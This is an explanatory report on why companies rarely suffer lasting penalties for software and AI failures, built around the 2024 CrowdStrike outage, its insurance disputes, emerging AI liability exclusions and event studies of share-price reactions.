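# Why AI failures seldom bring companies lasting penalties, compared with the CrowdStrike outage and other software failures

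## The 2024 CrowdStrike outage and what counts as a lasting penalty

A company whose software fails on a large scale can lose money in four ways. Investors can sell its shares, customers can leave or demand discounts, courts can order it to compensate the people it harmed, and regulators can fine it or restrict what it sells. These penalties give the company much of its financial reason to prevent the next failure. People disagree about whether they are large enough to prevent failures, both in ordinary software and in AI systems.

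The outage that the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike caused on 19 July 2024 is a useful first case because CrowdStrike published the cause in detail and enough time has passed to see how the outage affected the company.

### What went wrong on 19 July

CrowdStrike sells a security service, Falcon, mainly to large organisations. Falcon consists of a cloud platform and a program called the sensor, which is installed on each of the customer's computers (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024, *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*). The sensor monitors what runs on the machine, blocks what looks malicious and sends data to the cloud for analysis. CrowdStrike counted 298 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, among its customers.

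Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security tools run there. A program in the kernel can see activity across the whole machine, is hard for intruders to switch off, and can start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs do. But kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", so a fault there can stop the whole computer, whereas Windows can close a crashed word processor and carry on.

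CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It also sent out small configuration files, called channel files, containing patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, explained these updates to Congress in September 2024, at a hearing transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). CrowdStrike released ten to twelve of them a day and, because it regarded them as data rather than code, sent each one to all customers in a single session instead of in stages.

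CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a small fault introduced in February 2024, when the company gave the sensor a new way to spot attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. A definitions file listed 21 values for the sensor to compare against each pattern, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no problems for months because the company's tests and early channel files all had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st place, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike released Channel File 291, which carried the named-pipe patterns, four times in March and April without trouble.

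On 19 July CrowdStrike sent a new version in which one pattern required a particular value in the 21st place. The company's checking tool compared the file with the definitions file, which also listed 21 items, and approved it. On customers' machines the sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. The code didn't check the length of the list, so the sensor read memory beyond its end, and Windows crashed with a blue error screen. Microsoft confirmed the out-of-bounds read from crash reports sent by customers' machines.

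### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Only Windows machines that ran a recent version of the sensor and were online during that window could receive it. Even so, Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines.

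Withdrawing the file protected only computers that had not yet downloaded it. On the others, the sensor started during boot, read the stored file and crashed Windows again, often before the machine could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to reboot and try the download again, preferably over a network cable, because wired machines connect sooner than those on wifi. Some machines recovered after several attempts.

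Someone had to repair the rest by hand. This meant starting each computer in safe mode or the Windows recovery environment, deleting the bad file from CrowdStrike's folder and restarting, according to Gergely's article *The biggest-ever global outage* in the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter. If the disk was encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker, the technician might first have to find that machine's recovery key. Few office workers could do this alone, and one administrator posted a picture of 120 of the 2,000 laptops that needed repair. CrowdStrike introduced an automated fix on 22 July. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows sensors were online, which is within the normal weekly variation.

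The affected machines were a small share of all Windows computers, but many ran services that other people depended on. Delta, American, United, Allegiant and Spirit grounded flights. Most airlines recovered over the weekend, but Delta had cancelled more than 5,500 flights by the following Monday and accounted for about two-thirds of that day's cancellations worldwide, according to Cho and colleagues. Banks had trouble processing transactions. Hospitals cancelled surgeries, the emergency number in Alaska stopped working, the British channel Sky News could not broadcast, and McDonald's closed some restaurants in Japan because the tills were down. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the outage as potentially one of the largest IT outages in history and attributes it to human error, not an attack.

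At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses and described Parametrix as an insurance company. Such estimates don't cover every kind of harm. An engineer writing for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, thought it likely that the loss of hospital and emergency capacity had killed some people or done them lasting harm, but named no specific case.

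### Who failed, and what a lasting penalty is

The *developer* is the company that makes an AI model or a piece of software, and the *deployer* is the company that uses it in its own business or product. On 19 July, CrowdStrike was the developer and Delta was a deployer. A passenger stranded in Atlanta was neither. Software failures often harm people in the passenger's position, who bought nothing from the developer and so can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

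An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or people's reliance on it, causes harm or unauthorised access. The CrowdStrike outage was not an AI incident by this definition. Falcon contains machine-learning models, but the company describes the channel files as separate from them, and Meyers said no when the committee's chairman asked whether an AI had decided to launch the update. The outage therefore serves as a comparison. If the makers of ordinary software also receive light penalties, then light penalties for AI failures need no explanation specific to AI.

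A *lasting penalty* is a cost to the responsible company that either persists for a year or more or is large relative to the company's revenue or value. Losing a group of large customers who do not return would meet the first condition, but a fall in share price that reverses within months would not. Whether a cost is large depends on the company. A $10 million fine could close a start-up, but it would have taken about three days of CrowdStrike's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment), which was more than $1.1 billion for the twelve months to July 2024. There is no sharp line at which a cost becomes large, so some cases will be arguable.

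The four sources of penalty also overlap. Investors who sell right after a failure are guessing how many customers will leave and how much the company will pay in damages and fines. Adding the fall in the company's market value to its later fines and lost sales would therefore count some of the same money twice.

### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs B and lowers the chance of a failure by d. The failure would do total harm L, and a share s of that harm would come back to the company through the four kinds of penalty. The precaution is worth buying

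- for society, if d × L is greater than B;
- for the company, if d × s × L is greater than B.

The two conditions differ only by s. In a purely illustrative case, L is $5.4 billion, the company bears 2 percent of it, and the precaution lowers the chance of failure by 5 percentage points. Society would gain $270 million from the precaution (0.05 × $5.4 billion), and the company would gain 2 percent of that, or $5.4 million. If the precaution costs $50 million, a company that considers only its own finances will not buy it, although society would gain more than five times the cost. Buying it would make financial sense for the company only if s exceeded about 18.5 percent ($50 million ÷ $270 million).

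The reasoning comes from the law of accidents. Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit expressed it as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while the man employed to watch it was ashore. As Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* summarises the rule, liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the injury, L. The yardstick above replaces P with d, because most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, and adds s, the share of the harm that a party pays for. Hand didn't need s because he was deciding whether someone had been careless, and a careless party that pays for the whole injury has an s of 100 percent. Its own calculation then matches society's, which is why many economists expect negligence law,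 under the right conditions, to produce about the right amount of care. The two calculations differ when the law or the market makes whoever could have prevented the harm bear only part of it.

The obvious precaution for CrowdStrike was a staged rollout, in which it would send the file to a few machines, wait, and then send it to more. This would have kept the bug from reaching everyone but would not have made the bug itself less likely, so d is best read as the reduction in the chance of a failure at full scale.

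The cost B is harder to estimate because a security company's customers pay for fast protection. The USENIX article points out that a gradual rollout leaves some customers exposed to a new kind of attack for longer, so they would bear part of B along with CrowdStrike. It adds that a fault this severe usually appears within minutes, so a short pause in the rollout would have been enough to catch it.

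Security technologist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that staging is a heavy burden because it takes up engineers' time and can take months to do properly for critical software. In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, published on Schneier on Security in July 2024, within a week of the outage, they argue that an executive who looked at the incentives would be right to take the risk and skip it.

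CrowdStrike's next steps fit that account poorly. On the day of the outage, it wrote a patch to count the fields. It added the missing length check six days later, and reported on 6 August that staged deployment of channel files was in place. It already released its program code in stages, which must have helped. Setting up the slower releases took less than three weeks, though these dates don't show how much of a burden they were for the company afterward.

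Staging updates was also a well-known precaution. Swalwell reminded the hearing that another security firm, Symantec, crashed its customers' Windows machines with a faulty update in 2007 and then began releasing updates incrementally. If staging was cheap and familiar, CrowdStrike may have misjudged d, believing that a data file could not bring down a computer. The yardstick describes a company that calculates correctly and decides against care, but it does not show that CrowdStrike made this calculation. A larger penalty does less to prevent an accident that nobody thought possible.

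### The claim about AI failures

Schneier and Raghavan also make the broader claim that the market does not "sufficiently penalize such companies for the impact their mistakes can have". They write that share prices dip and recover, regulators impose minor penalties, class actions settle, and insurance reduces the remaining losses. On their account, the yardstick's s is small for every source of penalty. They give no figures, and they wrote too early to know how CrowdStrike itself would fare.

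The corresponding claim about AI is that incidents seldom bring the responsible company a lasting penalty. Evidence against it would include a developer or deployer whose sales or market value were still lower a year after an incident, if the loss could be traced to the incident rather than the wider market. A judgment, settlement or fine that took a large part of a year's revenue would also count, as would an order that kept a product off the market. News of a lawsuit would not count, since many suits end without a penalty, nor would a one-day fall in the share price.

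One or two cases of heavy penalties would not disprove the claim that AI failures seldom bring lasting ones, but a pattern among such cases might. For example, if heavy penalties followed whenever an AI system physically injured someone, or whenever the company needed a regulator's permission to operate, the claim would hold only for failures with neither feature. A company could then work out in advance which kind of failure it was risking.

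For recent AI incidents, the lack of a lasting penalty so far is weak evidence that none will come. By December 2026, CrowdStrike had had more than two years to lose customers and lawsuits. An AI incident from the summer of 2026 cannot yet have led to a penalty that lasted a year, and a court may not hear a case about it until 2028.

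## Adding up the loss and finding who paid it

We can trace some of the money lost in July 2024 through two years of insurance claims and court filings. A ledger of the losses starts with the total, L in the yardstick, then records who bore it at first, how much their insurers repaid, and how much the company at fault eventually bore. Only the last entry counts towards s. An insurer's payment to an airline reduces the airline's loss, but it costs CrowdStrike nothing unless someone then collects from CrowdStrike.

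The ledger also prevents double counting. When an airline reimburses a stranded passenger for a $200 hotel bill and an insurer then reimburses the airline, the total loss is still $200.

### The $5.4 billion estimate

Parametrix monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. Its full analysis, *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), draws on the status reports of about 6,000 technology companies. Around 300 of them report an interruption on a normal workday, but 700 did on 19 July. The companies classed 39 percent of those interruptions as critical, up from 18 percent. Parametrix concluded that the outage had disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, and used its own financial model to estimate the direct loss in each sector. It didn't publish the model's formula, so outsiders can't rerun the calculation.

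Direct loss here means lost revenue and increased expenses, as the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains. Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion, and banks lost $1.15 billion, according to Parametrix's press release *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). The six airlines in the group lost about $860 million, an average of $143 million each, while the 130 manufacturers lost only $36 million in total.

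Two airlines' figures provide a rough check on the airline estimate. Delta put its loss at $500 million and United has since claimed $113.7 million, which would leave about $246 million for the other four airlines. The companies didn't all count the same things, but the estimate, made within five days of the outage, seems to have been of the right order of magnitude.

The $5.4 billion is too narrow a measure of L. It leaves out Microsoft, every company outside the Fortune 500, the knock-on losses of businesses that depended on the affected ones, passengers' lost time, and patients' delayed operations. In one respect it may be too high, because a sale that one company lost and a competitor gained is no loss to society as a whole. People also quote totals of $10 billion for the outage. A worldwide figure of that size is compatible with Parametrix's, given how much Parametrix left out, but it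 deserves little weight unless whoever quotes it shows how it was calculated.

### How much of the loss was insured

Parametrix expected insurers to repay 10 to 20 percent of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. It based that ratio on past studies rather than claims. Large companies usually agree to bear a large first part of any loss, called the retention, and buy little cover compared with what a long outage could cost them. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, gave a wider range of $400 million to $1.5 billion, CIO Dive reported. A loss at the top of that range could have been the worst single one in 20 years of cyber insurance. Even so, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter called the loss "sizable but manageable", according to Fortune (2024).

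Contingent business interruption insurance covers income a company loses when a supplier's systems fail. Under a typical clause quoted by the insurance publisher IRMI, the insurer pays only if the interruption outlasts a waiting period. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought that many American companies had no valid claim because waiting periods often run to 8 or 12 hours and CrowdStrike had issued its fix before most Americans woke up. That reasoning holds only for companies whose computers recovered quickly, and United's technicians repaired more than 26,000 devices one at a time, according to CIO Dive. More than 200 clients of the broker Marsh had warned of possible claims by early August, but *Global IT Outage Could 'Create New Types' Of Cyber-Cover* (Croucher, 2024) reported in September that businesses had had little success.

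A later outage shows that a failure's length is a poor guide to its cost. In November 2026 a fault introduced during a network upgrade disrupted Microsoft 365, an email and office service, for about 38 hours. That far exceeded the usual insurance waiting periods, but CyberCube thought the insured loss would most likely be under $100 million, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026). Most businesses can take payments without email, and their staff had other ways to reach one another. The broker Acrisure put the same loss at $700 million, so estimates made in the first week can differ by a factor of seven.

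### United's claim and the Homesite dispute

United's claim is more useful than these models because it contains a real company's accounting. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) describes the complaint the airline filed in federal court in Chicago on 21 July 2026. United says the outage made it cancel more than 1,600 flights, about 12 percent of its schedule, and stranded more than 200,000 passengers. It puts the loss it believes its insurance covers at $113.7 million.

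United had a retention of $50 million and up to $200 million of cover above it. Several insurers had sold that cover in layers, each paying only once the loss had used up the layers below. On these figures, United would bear $50 million and insurers would bear $63.7 million. The insured share, 56 percent, is much larger than Parametrix expected for the Fortune 500 as a whole. United says seven insurers reviewed the claim and paid their full limits.

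The eighth insurer, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million. It had sold half of a $10 million layer of coverage that begins once the loss, including United's retention, reaches $95 million. Indian Harbor sold the other half and, according to United, paid in full on identical terms.

Much of the dispute concerns $20.4 million that United spent on stranded passengers' meals, hotels, transport, cash payments and travel credits. Without that money, the covered loss is $93.2 million, which is too low to reach Homesite's layer of coverage, so Homesite owes nothing. United's policy covers compensation that the airline is "legally liable to pay" for a cancellation. United says the US Department of Transportation directed it to look after its passengers and warned of penalties of $75,000 per violation. The penalties would total $120 million if each cancelled flight counted as a violation, or $15 billion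 if each stranded passenger did. Homesite replies that United has named no specific law requiring the payments. It also says United called its travel certificates "gestures of goodwill" and issued them without the insurers' written consent.

Homesite also objects to the revenue that United says it lost on later flights that ran as scheduled, but its central argument is that United is trying to collect twice. Romero (2026) reports in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* that the insurer alleges third parties had already compensated United for some of its outage losses, and that United counted this money towards its $50 million retention instead of subtracting it from the claim. If the third parties paid United more than about $18.7 million, subtracting their payments would bring the loss below $95 million even with all the passenger compensation included.

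Homesite makes the allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something that a party believes but cannot yet prove from its own knowledge. Neither Romero nor the aviation news service ch-aviation names the third parties. The policy clause that Homesite cites mentions money collected from an "Outsource Provider", so CrowdStrike may be one of them, but this is a guess. Their identity would affect who bore the loss, because a payment from CrowdStrike, unlike one from another insurer, would be a cost to the company at fault.

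Mediation failed in April 2026, and the court scheduled a status hearing for 10 September. United has succeeded with seven insurers, but Jonathan Meer, a lawyer quoted in Wilson Elser's *Meer Quoted in Law360 on the Coverage Implications of United's CrowdStrike Fight* (2026), points out that insurers in the upper layers may each reach their own view of the same loss.

The closest precedent favours airlines. In July 2016 a computer failure disrupted Southwest Airlines for three days and affected about 475,000 customers. Liberty had sold Southwest $10 million of insurance for covered losses above $50 million, but refused to pay because it thought the covered loss never reached that threshold. A trial court sided with Liberty, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling in 2024.

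In January 2026 the trial court read the policy broadly, as Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026) explains. The policy covered costs that Southwest would not have incurred "but for" the interruption, and the court took those words to mean "except for" it. The court also let Southwest continue with its claim that Liberty had acted in bad faith by refusing to pay. United can use the court's reading of "but for" against the suggestion that its hotel bills were optional. But the Texas ruling does not bind a court in Illinois, and United's policy has its own wording about what the law required. The Southwest ruling also came nine and a half years after the failure and still left questions for a trial.

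### Whether insurers can collect from the software maker

An insurer that has paid a claim can often take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss. This is called subrogation, and it is the main way a developer could still end up paying for an insured customer's loss. But the insurer acquires only the rights the customer had, so if the customer signed a contract that caps what the supplier owes, the cap generally binds the insurer too. CrowdStrike's contract with Delta limits liability and excludes consequential damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from a failure, according to the security association ASIS International. An insurer that paid a customer with such a contract might recover very little, and might decide a lawsuit isn't worth the cost.

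In August 2024, CrowdStrike expected to offer customers about $60 million in discounts, longer subscriptions and other incentives, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

| Ledger entry | Fortune 500, as Parametrix estimated | United, by its own complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $5.4 billion | $113.7 million |
| Repaid by insurers | $0.54–1.08 billion | $63.7 million if all of them pay |
| Left with the customer | $4.3–4.9 billion | $50 million |
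| Returned by CrowdStrike | Part of a $60 million package for all customers | Unknown |

Even if the whole $60 million had gone to Fortune 500 companies, it would have equaled about 1.1 percent of their estimated loss. The $60 million is only one of the costs that make up s.

### How insurers have treated AI losses since 2025

United's policy paid for the airline's own losses, whereas liability insurance pays what a company owes to people it has harmed. Insurers have made their most visible changes over AI in liability policies. Before 2025, most of these policies did not mention AI, so they may have covered AI losses because nothing excluded them. Insurers call this silent cover. The law firm Fenwick compares it with cyberattacks, which insurers first covered silently, then excluded from general policies and insured under separate ones.

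In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. The exclusion removes cover for the use or development of AI, and even for a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

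Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, followed with three optional forms that took effect in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which businesses buy in case they injure someone or damage property. One form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, when any of these arises from generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, and the third excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI in a company's products or finished work. The forms' definition of generative AI would include almost any chatbot. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports that they define it as a system trained on data that can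 "create content or responses".

It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. A founder of Testudo, a start-up that insures AI liability, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt Verisk's forms immediately, but he had a product to sell to companies that lost their cover. In July 2026 a Verisk vice president who had helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were using them. Two months later Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a split market in which most insurers' wording still did not mention AI.

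Insurers have prepared to exclude more AI losses. Most American states require them to file new wording with a regulator, and the data firm Insuraviews analysed more than 40,000 forms filed between January and 21 April 2026. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that about 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay for very large claims once the ordinary policy runs out. Seven insurers made more than 60 percent of the AI filings, and regulators rejected less than 1 percent. But an insurer may file a form just to have it ready, then add it only to policies that look risky. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

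Other insurers sell the cover that these forms remove. Munich Re and Armilla offer policies for generative AI. Testudo's policy covers financial loss from an AI system's errors, along with defamation, copyright claims, injury, property damage and leaks of protected data.

### Whether insurance makes companies more or less careful

If insurance repays a fraction c of what a failure costs the responsible company, a precaution saves the company only (1 − c) × d × s × L. The precaution in the earlier illustration was worth $5.4 million to the company, but it would be worth only $1.08 million if insurance repaid 80 percent of the company's costs from a failure. Economists call this effect "moral hazard": insurance weakens the company's incentive to take care.

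The insurer could expect to save the other $4.32 million by paying fewer claims. If it can check that the company has taken the precaution, it can pass the saving on as a lower premium, which makes the precaution worth $5.4 million to the company again. The insurer could also refuse to cover companies that don't take the precaution. Because an insurer sees failures at many companies, it may judge d better than any one of them. An insurer that remembered Symantec's faulty update of 2007 might have asked CrowdStrike why it sent channel files to everyone at once.

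A premium discount can't do more than this. The insurer saves only on claims it would have paid, and a liability insurer doesn't pay for harm its policyholder isn't liable for. Even perfect pricing therefore leaves the company with the original d × s × L. In the illustration, that is still $5.4 million, while the precaution costs $50 million.

An exclusion sets c to zero, which should make a company more careful if it knows about the exclusion and can pay for the harm. But Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, says many businesses have lost AI cover without realising it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). If a company can't pay, the exclusion also leaves the injured person with less.

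There is little evidence so far that insurers have made software or AI companies safer. Parametrix, which has good reason to want safer suppliers, wrote after the CrowdStrike outage that insurers have "limited influence" over how service providers release their software. It advised insurers to work out how many of their policyholders depend on the same supplier. This protects an insurer from too many claims at once but doesn't prevent the supplier from failing.

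Insurers also have to find out which precautions work for AI. Kenneally says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents, so insurers can't simply reuse their cyber-policy checklists. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that one start-up, Harbor, has raised $10 million and plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block harmful actions, and insure the remaining risk. The presenters of the Insuraviews data expect more insurers to restore cover for companies that disclose their use of AI and allow audits of it.

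Testudo took a lighter approach and promised customers no "invasive, time-consuming audits". It planned to insure businesses that build other companies' AI into their operations but not, at least at first, the developers that sell it. Its prices could therefore encourage only the businesses using the AI to take more care.

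## Checking whether investors and customers punished the company

Investors and customers can penalise a company without going to court, and investors usually move first. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, made $461 million on paper from the first day's fall in CrowdStrike's shares (Reinicke, *CrowdStrike’s outage was a blessing in disguise for short sellers*, 2024).

A lower share price is a loss for shareholders, but it takes no cash out of the company. It affects the company mainly when the company uses its own shares to pay staff or buy other businesses, and CrowdStrike does both. In November 2026 it agreed to buy Zscaler, another security company, by giving 1.135 of its own shares, together worth $260.41 at the time, for each Zscaler share, according to Morningstar's *CrowdStrike to Buy Zscaler in $43.9 Billion Stock Swap* (2026). At its share price just after the outage,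 adjusted for a later share split, CrowdStrike would have needed almost four shares to pay the same amount.

### How an event study works

If a share falls 3 percent on a day when the whole market falls 3 percent, it probably hasn't reacted to news about the company. An *event study* accounts for the market's movement and estimates, in six steps, how much of a share-price move is due to one piece of news.

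1. Choose the event window, meaning the days on which the news could have moved the price. *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015) starts its window a day early, in case investors learned something before the announcement.
2. Choose an earlier estimation window, which shows how the share normally behaves. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of share indexes, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. The gap keeps early rumours out of the baseline.
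3. Fit a straight line to the estimation window: share's return = α + β × market's return. Here α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share moves with the market. The line gives an expected return for any day.
4. Subtract the expected return from the actual return. The difference is the *abnormal return*.
5. Add up the abnormal returns over the event window to get the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR.
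6. Compare the CAR with the share's ordinary noise. If σ is the typical size of the daily movements that the line failed to explain, and the window has n days, then t = CAR ÷ (σ × √n). Chance alone produces a t beyond ±1.96 only about one time in 20.

The last step assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, but share prices make large jumps more often than they would under a bell curve. *Comparing Alternatives to Measure the Impact of DDoS Attack Announcements* (2018) tested this on 225 periods around attacks that flood a website with traffic. The bell-curve method overstated the significance of the returns in about 6 percent of the periods and understated it in about 8 percent. The paper proposes comparing the CAR with the share's own past movements instead. *The echo chamber effect resounds on financial markets* (2022), a study of shares popular on Reddit, takes σ from the estimation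 window as usual but tests significance by ranking the returns, which avoids assuming a bell curve.

### CrowdStrike's first two trading days

Fortune (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's shares closed at $343.05 on Thursday 18 July and at $304.96 on Friday, the day of the outage. They fell another 13.5 percent on Monday. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.7 percent on Friday and rose about 1.1 percent on Monday. This example assumes that the estimation window gives an α of zero, a β of 1.2 and a σ of 2.5 percent, which are round numbers chosen for illustration.

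| | Friday 19 July | Monday 22 July | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing price | $304.96 | $263.91 | |
| Actual return | −11.1% | −13.5% | −24.6% |
| Expected return (1.2 × market) | −0.8% | +1.3% | +0.5% |
| Abnormal return | −10.3% | −14.8% | −25.0% |

The two-day noise is 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5 percent, so t is about −7 and chance is not a plausible explanation. The choice of β hardly matters because the market's moves on the two days nearly cancelled out. Any β between 0 and 2 gives a CAR between −24.6 and −25.4 percent.

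We estimate that the two-day abnormal loss was about $21.5 billion, compared with a market value of about $86 billion on 18 July 2024. Both estimates assume CrowdStrike had about 251 million shares, which we calculated from the $133.57 billion market value and $532 share price in CRN's *How CrowdStrike Mastered The Comeback*. That share count dates from well after the outage and is probably a little high.

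The abnormal loss of $21.5 billion was about four times the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500, so investors must have expected CrowdStrike to lose much future business as well as pay compensation. If they had been right, the company would have lost more than its largest customers did, and the $50 million precaution in the earlier illustration would have been cheap, because cutting the chance of a $21.5 billion loss by 5 percentage points is worth more than $1 billion.

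Investors also seemed to expect CrowdStrike's rivals to gain business from it. By 27 August, shares of SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had risen 25.4 and 8.3 percent since the outage, according to Claims Journal's *CrowdStrike Earnings to Shed Light on Fallout From Global Windows Outage* (2024). Some of the value that CrowdStrike's shareholders lost had therefore moved to its competitors' shareholders, so the penalty to CrowdStrike was only partly a loss to investors as a group.

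### The recovery, and what it can hide

The fall continued for about two weeks. finanzen.at's *Here's How the July Outage Is Affecting CrowdStrike Today* (2024) puts it at more than 35 percent, or about $30 billion on the same share count. By late August the shares had recovered to only 20 percent down, and they were up more than 5 percent for the year.

On 4 March 2025 the shares closed at $382.73, so the recovery took less than eight months. In July 2026 CrowdStrike split each share into four, as it had announced with its first-quarter results (CrowdStrike, 2026). Prices from before the split must be divided by four to compare them with later prices.

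| Date | Price at the time | Adjusted for the split | Change since 18 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2024 | $343.05 | $85.76 | |
| 22 July 2024 | $263.91 | $65.98 | −23% |
| 4 March 2025 | $382.73 | $95.68 | +12% |
| 20 November 2026 | $229.44 | $229.44 | +168% |
| About 1 December 2026 | $217 | $217 | +153% |

The November price follows from the terms of the Zscaler deal, and the December price comes from the headline of *CrowdStrike meldet starkes Quartal* (2026). Without the adjustment, the shares would appear to have lost a third of their value since the outage.

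The drop between the last two rows is unrelated to the July 2024 outage. BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike snaps up Zscaler in US$44B deal as cyber threats mount* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike's shares fell nearly 7 percent before the market opened on the day it announced the purchase. Because the company had grown so much since the outage, that fall was worth about $16 billion, while the 11 percent fall on the day of the outage was worth less than $10 billion. Headlines about billions lost are therefore a poor guide to how badly investors took the news, and percentages are a better one.

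A share price above its pre-outage level does not prove that the penalty had gone. If CrowdStrike's shares would have risen 30 percent by March 2025 without the outage, their 12 percent rise left them about 14 percent below where they would have been. The S&P 500, a rough guide to how the shares would have done without the outage, rose about 4 percent over the same months, much less than CrowdStrike. Other security companies would make a fairer comparison. About a year and a half after the outage, CRN noted that CrowdStrike's market value had edged past that of Palo Alto, whose shares had risen because investors expected it to take CrowdStrike's customers.

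After two years the comparison becomes nearly useless. An error of 0.05 percentage points a day in the expected return is trivial over two days but adds up to 12.5 points over a year of trading. Later events also affect the share price. In August 2026 CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, credited record sales to the "Mythos moment", the alarm over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which made companies spend more on security. Nobody can say what CrowdStrike would be worth today if demand for security had risen but the outage had never happened. But a penalty as large as the one investors priced in during July 2024 would be hard to reconcile with the company's later sales.

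### Studies of other cyber incidents

CrowdStrike's shares might have behaved unusually, so it helps to look at more companies. In *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) collected 776 news reports of cyber-attacks on companies listed in the United States between 2012 and 2022. They calculated expected returns with a three-factor model, which uses the market's return and measures of how small companies and cheaply priced companies are doing.

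The average abnormal return was −0.15 percent on the day of the news and −0.30 percent over three days (t = −2.22). Over 11 days it was −0.39 percent and no longer significant, and over 21 days it had shrunk to −0.19 percent. The worst single result over three days was −27.8 percent, so CrowdStrike's two-day figure of −25 percent would have been among the most extreme in the collection.

The study's best-known number, an average loss of $309 million on the first day, comes from multiplying the average return by the average company's value of $206 billion. This gives the correct average loss only if large and small companies lose the same percentage. If small companies fall further, as other evidence suggests, the method overstates the average loss. A few giant companies also pull up the average value, so most of the 776 companies were worth much less than $206 billion.

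Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, dispute that the average fall is distinguishable from zero, given the noise it is measured against. For 167 incidents at 73 North American companies over the same years, they found an average three-day CAR of between −0.74 and −0.89 percent, depending on the model, which is a larger fall than the other study's −0.30 percent.

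The usual test assumes that incidents are independent. But companies that suffer cyber incidents are often similar (many are technology firms) and their shares tend to move together, so 126 incidents provide less evidence than 126 independent ones would. The correction divides the t-statistic by √(1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation between their unexplained returns. With 48 companies, even an r of 0.012 gives a divisor of 1.25, which reduces the t-statistic by about a fifth.

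The second correction accounts for the news itself making prices more volatile. A σ taken from a quiet estimation window understates how widely returns vary in the days after an incident. In the version of the test with 126 incidents at those 48 companies, t is −2.58 before any correction. Correcting for correlation changes it to −2.10, which is still significant at the usual threshold, but correcting for volatility as well changes it to −1.23, which is not. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's t of −2.22 is similarly close to the threshold, so similar corrections might make it insignificant too.

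Incidents may still cost companies money. The best estimate remains a fall of about 0.8 percent, and the corrections change only how certain that estimate is. Maréchal and colleagues found a larger fall for data breaches, about 1.3 percent. The average loss from a breach was $1.9 billion but the median was $105 million, so a handful of very large companies account for most of the total.

They also review a 2018 study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno that counts against the idea of a quick recovery. It found that shares in companies with data breaches did about 3.5 percent worse than expected over the following year. Breached banks also lost deposits, and other breached companies lost sales. A loss of sales that lasts a year is a lasting penalty. The share-price result depends on an estimate of expected return, which is less reliable over long periods, but the falls in deposits and sales do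 not.

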